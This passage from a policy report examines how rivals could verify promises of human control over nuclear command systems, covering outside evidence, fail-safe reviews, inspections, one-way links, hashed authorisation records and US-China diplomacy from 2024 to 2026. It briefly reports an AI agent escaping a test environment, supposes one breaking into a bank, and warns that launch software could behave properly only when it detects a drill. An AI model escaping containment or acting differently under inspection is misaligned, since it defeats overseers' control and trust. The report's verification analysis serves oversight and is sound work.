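Budgets and contracts provide more specific evidence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two American projects. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, has announced plans for AI that combines data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Both projects are compatible with keeping a human in the loop. A contract to connect the output of such software to the launch network would be incriminating, but a government would probably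 classify it or hide it in a larger modernisation programme.

Baker lists procurement monitoring among the established methods of nuclear verification. It works best when a forbidden activity needs unusual goods, such as centrifuge parts, but automating a launch order may require no such goods. Contract titles can also mislead. In 2020 a Chinese military unit reportedly bought an AI-based "early warning platform" from the company EverSec, but the platform was for warning of cyberattacks.

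Technical papers show what a country's researchers can do and what worries them. Saalman cites a report that China's Air Force Early Warning Academy worked on AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles, which would be useful for warning. Such a paper does not show that the armed forces have adopted the method, and much Chinese writing on the subject analyses American systems. An absence of papers can also be evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that the work had become secret. If papers on AI in missile warning suddenly stopped appearing, that might deserve the same attention, though researchers also stop publishing when a project fails.

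Testimony by commanders is useful because legislators can question the speaker. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command told senators there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which implies that the gap still existed. A year later his successor said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

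The successor's sentence could refer mostly to office and intelligence software, although it sounds like a rapid change in nuclear command. The successor was describing the analysis of "vast data streams" and citing a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. Commanders who want money for AI also have reason to make it sound important. If the United States were breaking its promise, a commander would have to lie in public or discuss the matter only in a closed session.

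During exercises, a rival can observe a command system in operation by tracking missile launches on radar and measuring how quickly messages follow one another. If a launch order regularly followed a simulated warning within two seconds, a person would have had no time to consider the warning. But a fast order could also come from a script prepared for the drill, and a slow one could come from software with a deliberate delay. When the Soviet Union flight-tested Perimeter's command missiles, foreign radars could have tracked the flights, but the tracks would not have shown whether a person had ordered the launches.

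Outsiders can see only part of how a state staffs its launch and warning posts. Analysts can count vehicles and new dormitories in satellite images, and intercepted messages may reveal shift changes. Emptying the launch posts would eventually leave traces, but keeping the crews and taking away their power to stop a launch would not. Mobile launchers also need drivers and guards whether a person or a machine gives the launch order. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether staffing can reveal automation.

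Alert practice offers better, though indirect, evidence. If warheads are stored separately from their missiles, people have to move and mount them before any launch, whatever the software does. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* reports SIPRI's estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, most of them Russian or American. SIPRI also thinks that China and India "may now occasionally deploy a small number" of mounted warheads in peacetime, but satellites cannot see inside a closed silo to confirm this. High alert makes automation possible but is not itself a sign of it.

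Leaks and intelligence are the only outside methods that could reach the software itself, but they can take a long time. Western governments learned how large the secret Soviet biological weapons programme was only after the laboratory director Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Sources can also be wrong. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States relied partly on a defector, code-named Curveball, whose account of mobile biological laboratories was false.

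A state could instead hack its rival's command network to read the code. A rival that discovered the intrusion could not easily tell it from preparation for an attack, so the attempt might cause the fear that the promise was meant to reduce.

| Sign | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and law | Who is supposed to decide, and whether the wording has changed | That equipment and crews follow it | Most nuclear-armed states in some form; Israel publishes none |
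| Budgets and contracts | That a government is paying for a kind of software | What the software may do without approval | United States widely; Britain, France, China and India in part |
| Technical papers | Skills, interests and fears | That the armed forces use the method | United States and China widely; others patchily |
| Commanders' testimony | Stated aims, and sometimes progress | Anything secret | United States regularly; Britain and Russia occasionally |
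| Exercises | That a procedure exists and roughly how fast it runs | Who or what gave the order, or what would happen in a war | Mainly the United States and Russia, to states with good sensors |
| Staffing | That posts still have crews | That the crews can stop a launch | Some land bases; hardly any submarines |
| Alert practice | Whether people must prepare weapons first | How launch orders work once weapons are ready | Estimates for most states, weakest for Israel and North Korea |
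| Leaks and intelligence | Potentially the design itself | That nobody has changed it since | Unpredictable; strongest for governments with large intelligence services |

### Saalman's survey of three countries

Lora Saalman's survey, which SIPRI published in February 2026, is a thorough attempt to combine several of these signs. It covers China, India and the United States under three headings: nuclear posture, international norms and weapon systems. Saalman compared official documents with technical journals, contract records, press reports and company material, including many sources in Chinese. For the chapter on systems, she chose equipment with "the strongest potential for AI integration" and listed the functions that AI is thought to improve. The result is therefore partly a list of possible uses of AI, and many entries, such as drones and satellites, are outside NC3.

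The United States had by far the most official material. Its documents explain who advises the President, who proposes targets and which command looks after the Air Force's NC3 equipment. Saalman interprets an Air Force list as showing potential for AI in very-low-frequency receivers, aircrew terminals and the President's conference calls. The agency that maintains American warheads has published a strategy for using AI to design and monitor them, and OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident missile, and says the guidance system of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

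China came "a distant second" in official coverage. Its white papers give principles but few details of NC3, so Saalman relied on outside work such as a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute. According to that report, orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, straight to the launch units. Saalman also lists Chinese contracts for satellite image analysis, drone swarms and a machine-learning platform for decisions. Most of these date from 2020 and come from a single American study published in 2021. The decision platform went to the ground force, not the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles.

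In 2025, China returned to its older, broader wording on human control. Saalman treats this as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and may change, but it is weak evidence of any change in practice, because China has not withdrawn its 2024 affirmation with the United States.

Saalman found little official discussion of the subject in India. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and in her experience Indian envoys to the UN refused to discuss the link between AI and nuclear weapons. The most concrete evidence she found was about manufacturing, which would not show a rival who would order a launch. In 2025 the head of a defence laboratory said that it used AI to streamline the production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni.

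Saalman reports no AI system in any of the three countries that orders a launch or sends a launch order by itself. She argues that technical, press and industry sources provide "greater symmetric transparency" than official ones. Her argument is persuasive for aircraft, missiles and satellites, which companies advertise and journalists photograph, but much less so for NC3, where the best entries are American and even those mostly describe potential uses.

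### Why the open state can look worse

Raw counts of documented AI uses near nuclear command are a very poor basis for comparing states, because outsiders can find a larger share of projects in more open states, and nobody knows the real shares. An analyst who relied on these counts would probably rank the United States as the worst offender. In an invented example, the analyst finds 12 American projects and 4 Chinese ones. If outsiders can find 60 per cent of American projects but only 10 per cent of Chinese ones, the true totals are 20 and 40.

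Faults in American systems also come to light more easily. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses an alarming incident involving US military AI during the war with Iran, which CNN reported that September. A similar incident in the Chinese or North Korean armed forces might never become public, so readers who hear only of American incidents may conclude that American systems are the least safe.

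Openness also carries a military risk, because information that demonstrates compliance can give a rival an advantage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains. A government has another reason to publish less if its own publications are quoted as evidence against it.

But openness also makes a lack of reports more informative. To automate its launch orders in secret, the Pentagon would have to hide the change from most of Congress, auditors, contractors and journalists. Outside specialists also have some contact with the people involved. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes how researchers working on AI in NC3 met practitioners at Strategic Command's symposium that summer. The absence of any report of an automatic launcher is therefore mild evidence that the United States has none. A similar absence would be much weaker evidence for China, and almost none for North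 Korea. Even the American evidence is limited, since the Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988.

Analysts can reduce the distortion by comparing each state with its own past. If China began keeping many more warheads on its missiles, or the United States stopped answering questions about human control that it used to answer, the change would be informative even though the two countries publish very different amounts of information.

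### How much confidence each promise can earn

Outsiders can be moderately confident that some states are keeping a promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little of that confidence comes from direct evidence. It rests mainly on leaders' reluctance to give up the decision. Storing warheads apart from missiles also adds confidence, so there has been more reason to trust India's compliance than Russia's, and there is less reason to trust China's as it loads its silos. Openness adds some confidence in the United States. None of this would reveal an automatic system that a leader planned to switch on only in a crisis.

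A promise that also covers execution is slightly easier to check, because crews, command missiles and exercises leave some traces. A state would risk discovery if it removed every person from its launch posts, but probably not if it removed a single approval from a chain of five. Confidence should be low to moderate for the United States and low for most other states.

Outside evidence can give very little confidence that a state is keeping a promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. A contract may show that a state is buying AI for missile warning, but not whether an officer examines the raw data before passing on the result. Because "critical" is undefined, a rival that discovered a program whose output no one checked still could not be sure it was a breach.

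A promise covering all of NC3 is the hardest to confirm, because outsiders would need to know about every component, including the secret ones. It is also the easiest to disprove, because good evidence of one function running without human control would be enough. That evidence is most likely to come from the state that publishes the most.

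## Checking compliance with the other side's help

Outside evidence can show that a launch post still has a crew, but not that the crew can stop a launch. To check this, a rival needs help from the state that made the promise, which must decide how much of its command system it can safely reveal. The table lists seven measures, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Measure | What it can prove | What it may give away | Has any state accepted it? |
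|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of definitions and policy documents | What each government means by its promise | Almost nothing | Yes, the P5, for nuclear terms in general |
| Expert talks | How specialists interpret the promise, and which questions they avoid | Little, if participants are careful | Yes, mostly in unofficial talks |
| Fail-safe review with a published summary | That qualified people examined the safeguards | Weak points, if the summary is too specific | The United States released part of its 1992 review but nothing from its 2024 one |
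| Demonstration of the authorisation procedure | That the equipment on show waits for a person | Timing, staffing and message formats | No known case between rivals |
| Observed exercise | That the procedure works across several posts under time pressure | The same, plus parts of war plans | For conventional forces in Europe |
| Technical barrier | That a particular machine cannot send or carry out an order by itself | The layout of the network | States fit their own locks, but are not known to let rivals inspect them |
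| Sealed records of human authorisation | That nobody has altered the records since | The pace of activity, and the contents of any record opened | No |

### Definitions and expert talks

Two governments can make the same promise and mean different things by it. Su and colleagues explain that in China, NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American term also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. A joint promise to keep humans in control of NC3 might therefore cover American radars but not Chinese ones.

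The P5 have some practice in comparing terms. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints an early P5 conference statement about sharing definitions and information on doctrine and capabilities. According to the US National Academies, American and Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, which led to an official P5 glossary in 2015. The P5 (2021) submitted another glossary to the NPT conference on 31 December 2021. Both glossaries came before the current series of promises on human control.

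The closest work on AI is unofficial. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University (CISS) have brought together American and Chinese experts, who write parallel glossaries instead of a common one. The Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) sets three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they must know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon must be designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that control is effective. None of these conditions settles whether an officer has to examine an AI-generated warning. Progress is also slow, as the two sides proposed 20 terms and defined nine at a session in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

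An official exchange could be shorter and more pointed, with each government stating in writing whether switching on an automatic system in advance counts as a human decision. The answer would prove nothing about the government's equipment, but a government that had answered "no" could not later defend such a system by saying that a human had switched it on.

Talks allow follow-up questions. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the Brookings and Tsinghua group had met 14 times by June 2026. GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) summarises another meeting, part of an initiative to engage the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Participants in such talks cannot commit their governments, and they may not know how their own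 country's launch system works. Kimball complains that the nuclear-weapon states have held no sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. Washington and Beijing could hold such discussions in their new official dialogue on AI or through their planned channel for AI incidents.

### Fail-safe reviews

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) reports that the United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have conducted comprehensive fail-safe reviews of its own safeguards. A committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, carried out the first review between 1990 and 1992. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the committee approved more than 50 steps.

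The US government has released a heavily redacted version of the committee's report. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) shows that outsiders can learn little from it. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American organisation that campaigns for such reviews. The released parts discuss coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea. Pentagon documents from 1994 and 1995 mention plans to add the locks to missile submarines, and the navy apparently finished the work in 1996 or 1997. Outsiders cannot tell with much confidence whether any other recommendation led to changes in the weapons.

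Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022, and the reviewers finished in 2024. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet been briefed on the results. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* says that it has been, and NTI is probably better informed because it worked with Congress on the mandate.

The Biden administration released none of the second review. It reasoned that publishing part of it might lead other states to think they had to publish too, which would make them less likely to hold reviews, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). Withholding the review makes sense if the aim is to make weapons safer everywhere, but it does not reassure a rival, who cannot read what the review found.

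Unofficial talks with other nuclear-armed states have run into the same problem. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports that experts in Beijing agreed that a review needs no treaty, verification or sharing of results. Those terms make a review easier for China to accept but less useful to Washington. NTI (2025) summarises a separate meeting at which Pakistani participants argued that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make fail-safe measures credible.

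At a London meeting in October 2024, British officials opposed an American-style independent review, according to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). They pointed to a permanent in-house review and to a yearly review that the United States conducts under a 1958 defence agreement. The yearly review shows that a nuclear-armed state can let another government examine its safeguards. But the two countries are close allies, Russia sees none of the results, and British ministers cannot discuss the review mechanisms even with Parliament.

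France publishes more. Its defence code describes a system of "governmental control" in which one chain carries out nuclear orders and a separate chain handles security. Berghofer considers this a good example of explaining safeguards without revealing secrets. French officials took part in a Paris meeting on fail-safe reviews, recorded in NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), but they tend to avoid the term because they regard their system as specific to France.

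A published summary could reassure a rival by describing the scope of the review without revealing the faults it found. It could confirm that none of the reviewers held an operational post in the nuclear forces, list the parts of NC3 they examined, and state whether any AI system could send a launch order or stop an officer from cancelling one. The faults must stay secret because, as participants in the Pakistan talks noted, staff will disclose weaknesses only if they trust the reviewers not to expose or punish them. The summary should also be dated, since the second American review's analysis of threats from AI may already be out of date. Kimball would go further and require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

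### Demonstrations and observed exercises

In a demonstration, the host's officers would work through a launch order with dummy codes while foreign officers watched. The visitors would learn most from tests in which a required human action is missing. The host could simulate an attack and have nobody respond, or have one of two required officers refuse to act. If the equipment stays idle each time, it meets the illustrative clause's condition that no launch follows without a person's order, at least in that mode and on that day. A drill in which the officers complete the launch procedure would show less, because an engineer could programme an automatic system to wait for someone to turn a key whenever visitors are present.

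The visitors would also see how long each step takes, how many people it needs and where an attacker could interrupt it. The host could hide the true timing by adding random delays, and could use a training post instead of a live one, but each precaution would make the demonstration less convincing to the visitors.

There are partial precedents. In 2008 the Royal Navy let a BBC radio team record a practice firing on the missile submarine HMS *Vanguard*, but the BBC was not a rival. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian officers sat beside American ones in Colorado and watched American warning data, in case the date change caused computers to raise a false alarm, but they did not see launch procedures.

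An exercise is harder to stage than a demonstration because it involves several headquarters working under time pressure. Observers could see whether officers at one post question what they receive from another. European states have accepted foreign observers at large conventional exercises for decades, under the Vienna Document and its predecessors. Governments have been much more guarded about nuclear exercises because these rehearse war plans. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 only to give each other advance notice of major strategic exercises. The European Leadership Network suggests starting similarly, with voluntary notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

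A visit also proves more if inspectors choose the place and give little notice. Under New START, inspectors chose which base to visit and could give as little as 32 hours' notice. A similar rule for launch posts would leave the host less time to put a human back into an automated procedure, although 32 hours is still plenty of time to change a software setting.

### Barriers that keep software away from the launch order

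A one-way link, often called a data diode, could be the AI counterpart of the coded locks on American weapons. It has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Satellite data could pass through one such link to a warning model, and the model's results could pass through another to an officer's screen. The model would have no path to the equipment that sends launch orders. As a second barrier, the equipment at the launch post could be built to accept an order only after a person had inserted a physical key.

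Kimball proposes technical talks among the major nuclear-armed states on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network supports several layers of firebreaks and cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident is a good reason not to rely on instructions to keep a model inside its environment, though it does not show that such an agent could enter a nuclear network.

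A barrier is easier to check than a program because an inspector can take it apart. The host could offer 20 identical one-way links, let the visitors pick two to dismantle, and install the others. The visitors would then know that the design works, but not whether the host had run another cable around the installed links. To check that, they would have to trace the command post's wiring, which would give them information very useful for sabotage.

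Some barriers create dangers of their own. The 1992 committee studied devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. These would give people a last chance to correct the error, but an enemy who obtained the signal that triggers them might be able to disable the whole force. NTI found little public information on what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

### How a state could seal its records

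Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose a way to check human control after a weapon has fired. The two physicists, who wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, concede that verifying the absence of an autonomous mode in software is "virtually impossible". Their scheme would instead produce evidence that a person ordered a particular attack. It works as follows:

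1. The operator's console records the video and data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands given. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored on physical keys without which the weapon does not work.
2. The state keeps the part of the recording that covers the choice of target, the order to attack and the moments just before.
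3. A tamper-resistant device on the console stores a hash of that recording, which is a short digital fingerprint, together with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public.
4. The console's box sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires. The order must come before the shot.
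5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes and times. They do not see the recordings.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect that an attack was autonomous, the organisation asks for the recording. The state produces it, and the inspectors check that it matches the hash.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to reconstruct a long unknown file from its hash. Once the inspectors hold the hash of a recording, the state can't present a more flattering recording in its place without being detected, and the inspectors can't use the hash to watch the original.

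This protection is weaker for short records. A nuclear authorisation might consist of a time, a post number and the word "approved", and a rival could hash every plausible combination until one matched. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number *r* to the record *m* before hashing:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means the two are joined together. The state hands over *c* and keeps *r* and *m*. To open the record, it reveals both, and the inspectors recompute *c*. To show the approval while keeping the rest of the order secret, the state has to hash the parts separately, because a single hash can confirm only the complete record.

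A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the state sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Generative AI has since made convincing fake video easy to produce, and even a genuine recording could come from an officer who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The convention they designed the scheme for does not exist, and no arms control treaty in force requires such records.

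### Adapting the records to nuclear command

The scheme assumes that weapons fire fairly often and that an inquiry can follow. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and an inquiry after a nuclear launch would come too late to help, so the records would have to come from drills, tests of unarmed missiles and warnings that officers assess. Warnings are the most valuable because they are real events. A US Senate inquiry counted 147 false alarms over 18 months in 1979 and 1980 that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks.

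For a warning, the record could show when the alarm reached each officer, what other evidence they opened, and when and how they responded. For a launch drill, it could show each approval and any refusal. Inspectors would need to open some of these records routinely instead of waiting for a suspicious attack.

Each hash comes with a time, so a sudden run of entries from nuclear command posts could show that a country was raising its alert level, even if the records stayed sealed. A stolen database could therefore reveal more than the "strings of gibberish" that Gubrud and Altmann describe. The state could avoid this by handing over a fixed number of hashes every day, including dummies, and keeping the exact times inside the sealed records.

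The glass box would alarm any officer responsible for a launch network, because a rival who knows its design could use it to get into the network. The box should therefore receive copies of messages through a one-way link and be unable to send anything back. This rules out the fourth step of the original scheme, in which the console's box sends data to the weapon, so inspectors would lose some of the evidence that connects a particular order to a particular launch.

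Another weakness of drills is that software can recognise them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that fully controlled their emissions only when they detected an official test. A launch system could likewise require human approval in exercise mode and skip it in war, so records from real warnings and missile tests should carry more weight than records from drills.

### How many records to open

Suppose that a state has sealed records of all its exercise authorisations and that 5 per cent of them lack a human step. Inspectors choose records at random. Each has a 95 per cent chance of looking proper, so the probability that *n* checks reveal at least one fault is

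1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 30 checks, this is about 79 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 59 checks. The table shows how much the result depends on the fault rate.

| Share of records without a human step | Chance that 30 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |

The formula treats the stock of records as very large. If there were only 200 records, 10 of them faulty, and inspectors never drew the same record twice, 30 checks would find at least one faulty record about 81 per cent of the time.

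The calculation also assumes that the records are complete, but a state could choose not to record its automated exercises. Numbering the records in sequence and including the previous record's hash in each new one would expose a later deletion, but not an event that was never recorded. Outside evidence can help reveal such omissions, for example when a rival's radar tracks a missile test that has no record.

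The records must be selected at random after the state has handed over all its hashes, and neither side should control the draw. Each side could choose a secret number and give the other a hash of it. After exchanging hashes, both would reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine which records are selected. The hashes would prevent either government from changing its number after seeing the other's.

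The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a missing human step whenever they open a faulty record. If they recognise only half of these records, the chance of success with 30 checks falls from 79 to 53 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance requires 119 checks. Inspectors would be especially likely to miss an officer who approves everything without looking.

Fifty-nine clean records show that if at least 5 per cent of the recorded authorisations had lacked a human step, inspectors would probably have found such a case. They do not make it 95 per cent likely that the state is keeping its promise. A system that a government saves for a real war would not appear in the records, however many inspectors checked.

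### The system that stays hidden

That is the main objection to every measure in this section. A state can show its rival a command post full of attentive officers and keep an automatic launcher somewhere else. In the earlier example, the rival puts the chance of hidden automation at 10 per cent. Suppose that half of this suspicion is about automation that would show up in 5 per cent of the records, and half is about a separate system that would leave no trace in them. Thirty clean checks would lower the total suspicion from 10 to 6.3 per cent, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 5.3 per cent.

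Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, reply that inspections and national intelligence together should reveal any forbidden activity large enough to pose a serious strategic threat. They argue in their 2013 paper that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. This is persuasive for a swarm of armed drones, but much less so for software that passes an alarm to existing missiles. Still, a state cannot trust an untested launch system, and some tests, such as flights of command missiles, are visible.

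Another reply is to inspect the missiles' launch equipment, since a hidden system can launch a missile only if that equipment accepts its signal. If the equipment needs a key that a person must insert on the spot, secret computers elsewhere cannot launch the missile on their own. This is probably the best technical answer to the objection, and it means inspectors need to see only the launch posts instead of a whole command network. But it covers only the launchers they can visit, which excludes submarines at sea, and a government could fit a bypass after the inspectors had left.

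Insiders may notice violations that inspectors miss. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them. The value of such a law depends on whether a Russian or North Korean officer could follow it and survive.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of hidden facilities before. According to Baker, early inspections under the NPT concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Under newer agreements called Additional Protocols, states declare more sites, and inspectors can more easily investigate a suspicious place after a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failure in this stronger system, or in the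 strongest systems for limiting American and Russian weapons.

This record is encouraging, but the comparison with launch software is limited. Inspectors can find a secret enrichment plant by searching for uranium particles, but secret launch software leaves no such physical trace. Governments also opened civilian reactors more readily than they would open a nuclear command post. Baker's optimism about AI concerns the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips with built-in monitoring, a plan that would not cover a small warning model on a military server. Harack and colleagues gave low ratings in 2025 to the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons, which is another reason not to extend Baker's optimism to launch software.

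Baker's history is more useful for deciding where to begin. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the authority to expand quickly. To verify human control, two rivals could begin with written definitions and one demonstration at a training post, including the tests in which nobody gives an order and nothing should launch. Their agreement should let each side request another visit and require a written reason for any refusal.

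## A worked appraisal: the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

Washington and Beijing have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, which both governments published after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They may also have reached a broader understanding about military AI at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, but only the American side has described it. The two governments have not agreed on a definition of human control, and neither is known to have shown the other a launch procedure.

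### How China came to agree

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to work on the risks of AI but reached no agreement on nuclear weapons. In May 2024 officials from the two countries held talks on AI, and the United States publicly asked China to match the Western promise of human control over nuclear weapons. That September China declined to endorse the Seoul summit document, which repeated the promise. Two months later Xi accepted a promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

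Neither government has explained the change. After the Lima meeting, a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China.

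American persuasion may have helped, but the differences between the two texts probably mattered at least as much. The Seoul document covered warning, advice and execution, and dozens of governments helped shape it, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China negotiated it with one other government. China could therefore accept the Lima sentence without changing its mind about the Seoul wording, so the Lima statement is not evidence that China accepts human control of early warning.

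### One sentence in three official accounts

Each government published its own account of the presidents' conversation in Lima, where they signed nothing. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence comes between one about AI safety and one about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

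The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words about nuclear weapons, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. It leaves out the sentence on military AI and the American reference to AI risks. Later the same day, the ministry's spokesperson released a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both. It also uses the verb "affirmed" and lists the nuclear sentence among the "common understandings" that the leaders had reached. The omissions in the first text therefore do not show that China rejected either point.

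The Lowy Institute suggests that China's reluctance may show in its first account, where the nuclear promise is the last sentence of the main body. This placement is weak evidence of reluctance, because the promise ends a paragraph on AI, the White House also put it under AI, and it is not last in the spokesperson's text.

The sentence does not mention AI, but journalists wrote as though it did. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported an agreement that humans "and not artificial intelligence" should make the decision, and NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes it in much the same way. The surrounding paragraph supports that reading. For a drafter, the omission is an advantage because the sentence also covers systems such as a launcher controlled by a timer and a few seismic sensors, which would not be AI by most definitions but could still take the decision away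 from people.

### Two years with little official contact on AI

Biden had nine weeks left in office. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) judged that initiatives launched under a lame-duck president have little value. Sullivan admitted that Donald Trump's team had not assured him it would carry out the agreement.

The content of the commitment lasted better than that judgement implied. The Trump administration made its own human-in-the-loop promise in May 2026, and China has not withdrawn the Lima sentence. Official dialogue on AI did lapse, however. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held none since May 2024, six months before the Lima meeting.

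Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) reported in early September on plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the US side.

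Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue about "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), except that the fact sheet uses "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI". The White House said that the two countries had agreed to use this term, which Trump prefers, but the Chinese list does not use it.

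Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank would presumably qualify, but a fault in a missile-warning model might not, and either government would have strong reasons to keep such a fault in its own system secret.

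A separate item on the Chinese list matters more for a nuclear crisis. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", so it was still unfinished in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw such steps as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

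### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement about military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

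- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different promises. A rule that humans must be involved in every military decision AI makes would cover a drone choosing one truck to hit. A rule about "major military actions" might not, and nobody has defined "major". The last version covers only the start of an operation, so a general could approve an offensive and then leave software to pick the targets. Bessent was speaking in an interview and probably did not intend these distinctions, but the two governments would have had to choose between them in a written text.

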